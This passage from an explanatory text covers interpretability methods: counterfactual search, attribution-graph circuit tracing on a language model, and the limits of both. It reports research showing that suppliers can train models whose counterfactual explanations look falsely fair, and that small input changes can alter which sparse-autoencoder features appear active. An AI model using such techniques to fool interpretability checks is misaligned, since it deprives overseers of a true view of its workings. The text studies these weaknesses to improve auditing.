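Suppliers can exploit the search as well. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models for which the search found changes of similar size for different groups of people, so the models looked fair. After a slight adjustment to the starting input, the search found changes for one group that were up to 20 times smaller. Each counterfactual did change the output, but the larger ones were far from the smallest change that would have done so. A user who repeats the search from several starting points has a better chance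 of noticing this.

### Tracing the computation inside a model

Researchers can also follow a model's computation from one internal feature to the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method for doing this with attribution graphs. They applied it to text, so the "regions" are words in a prompt, not parts of a picture.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a replacement for part of the network. It reproduces the output of the network's main processing layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to interpret than single neurons. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible next words. Extra nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each arrow shows how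 much one node contributes to another. The researchers then remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. A saliency map could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital", but not the intermediate step through Texas.

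To test the graph, the researchers changed features inside the original model. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is stronger evidence than a plausible picture because it tests a prediction about what the model will do.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave insight they considered satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the stand-in predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the cases. The original graphs also took as given the model's attention patterns, which determine the words it draws information from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method so that a graph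 can also help to explain why the model attends to a particular word.

A graph by itself can fail the X-ray test. For the "both" rule, it could show the shadow and the label feeding one active feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which produces the diagnosis. But a network can compute the "either" rule as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where the ReLU is off when both regions are visible. A graph that includes only active features would then connect neither region to the diagnosis, even though either is enough to cause it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that inactive features can matter and that their graphs leave them out.

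The validation step does pass the test, because switching off the feature for the hospital's label distinguishes the two rules, just as covering the label on the film does. Switching off the feature is also more precise than covering the label when two concepts occupy the same pixels. But it depends on finding the right features, since a second, overlooked feature for the label could keep the output high and make the label seem unnecessary.

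Attackers can also manipulate internal features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the stand-in that Anthropic used. In most of their scenarios, small changes to a language model's input manipulated which features appeared active without notably changing the model's output. They did not attack attribution graphs, but a graph consists of active features and their connections, so an attacker who can control which features appear active may be able to change the graph too.
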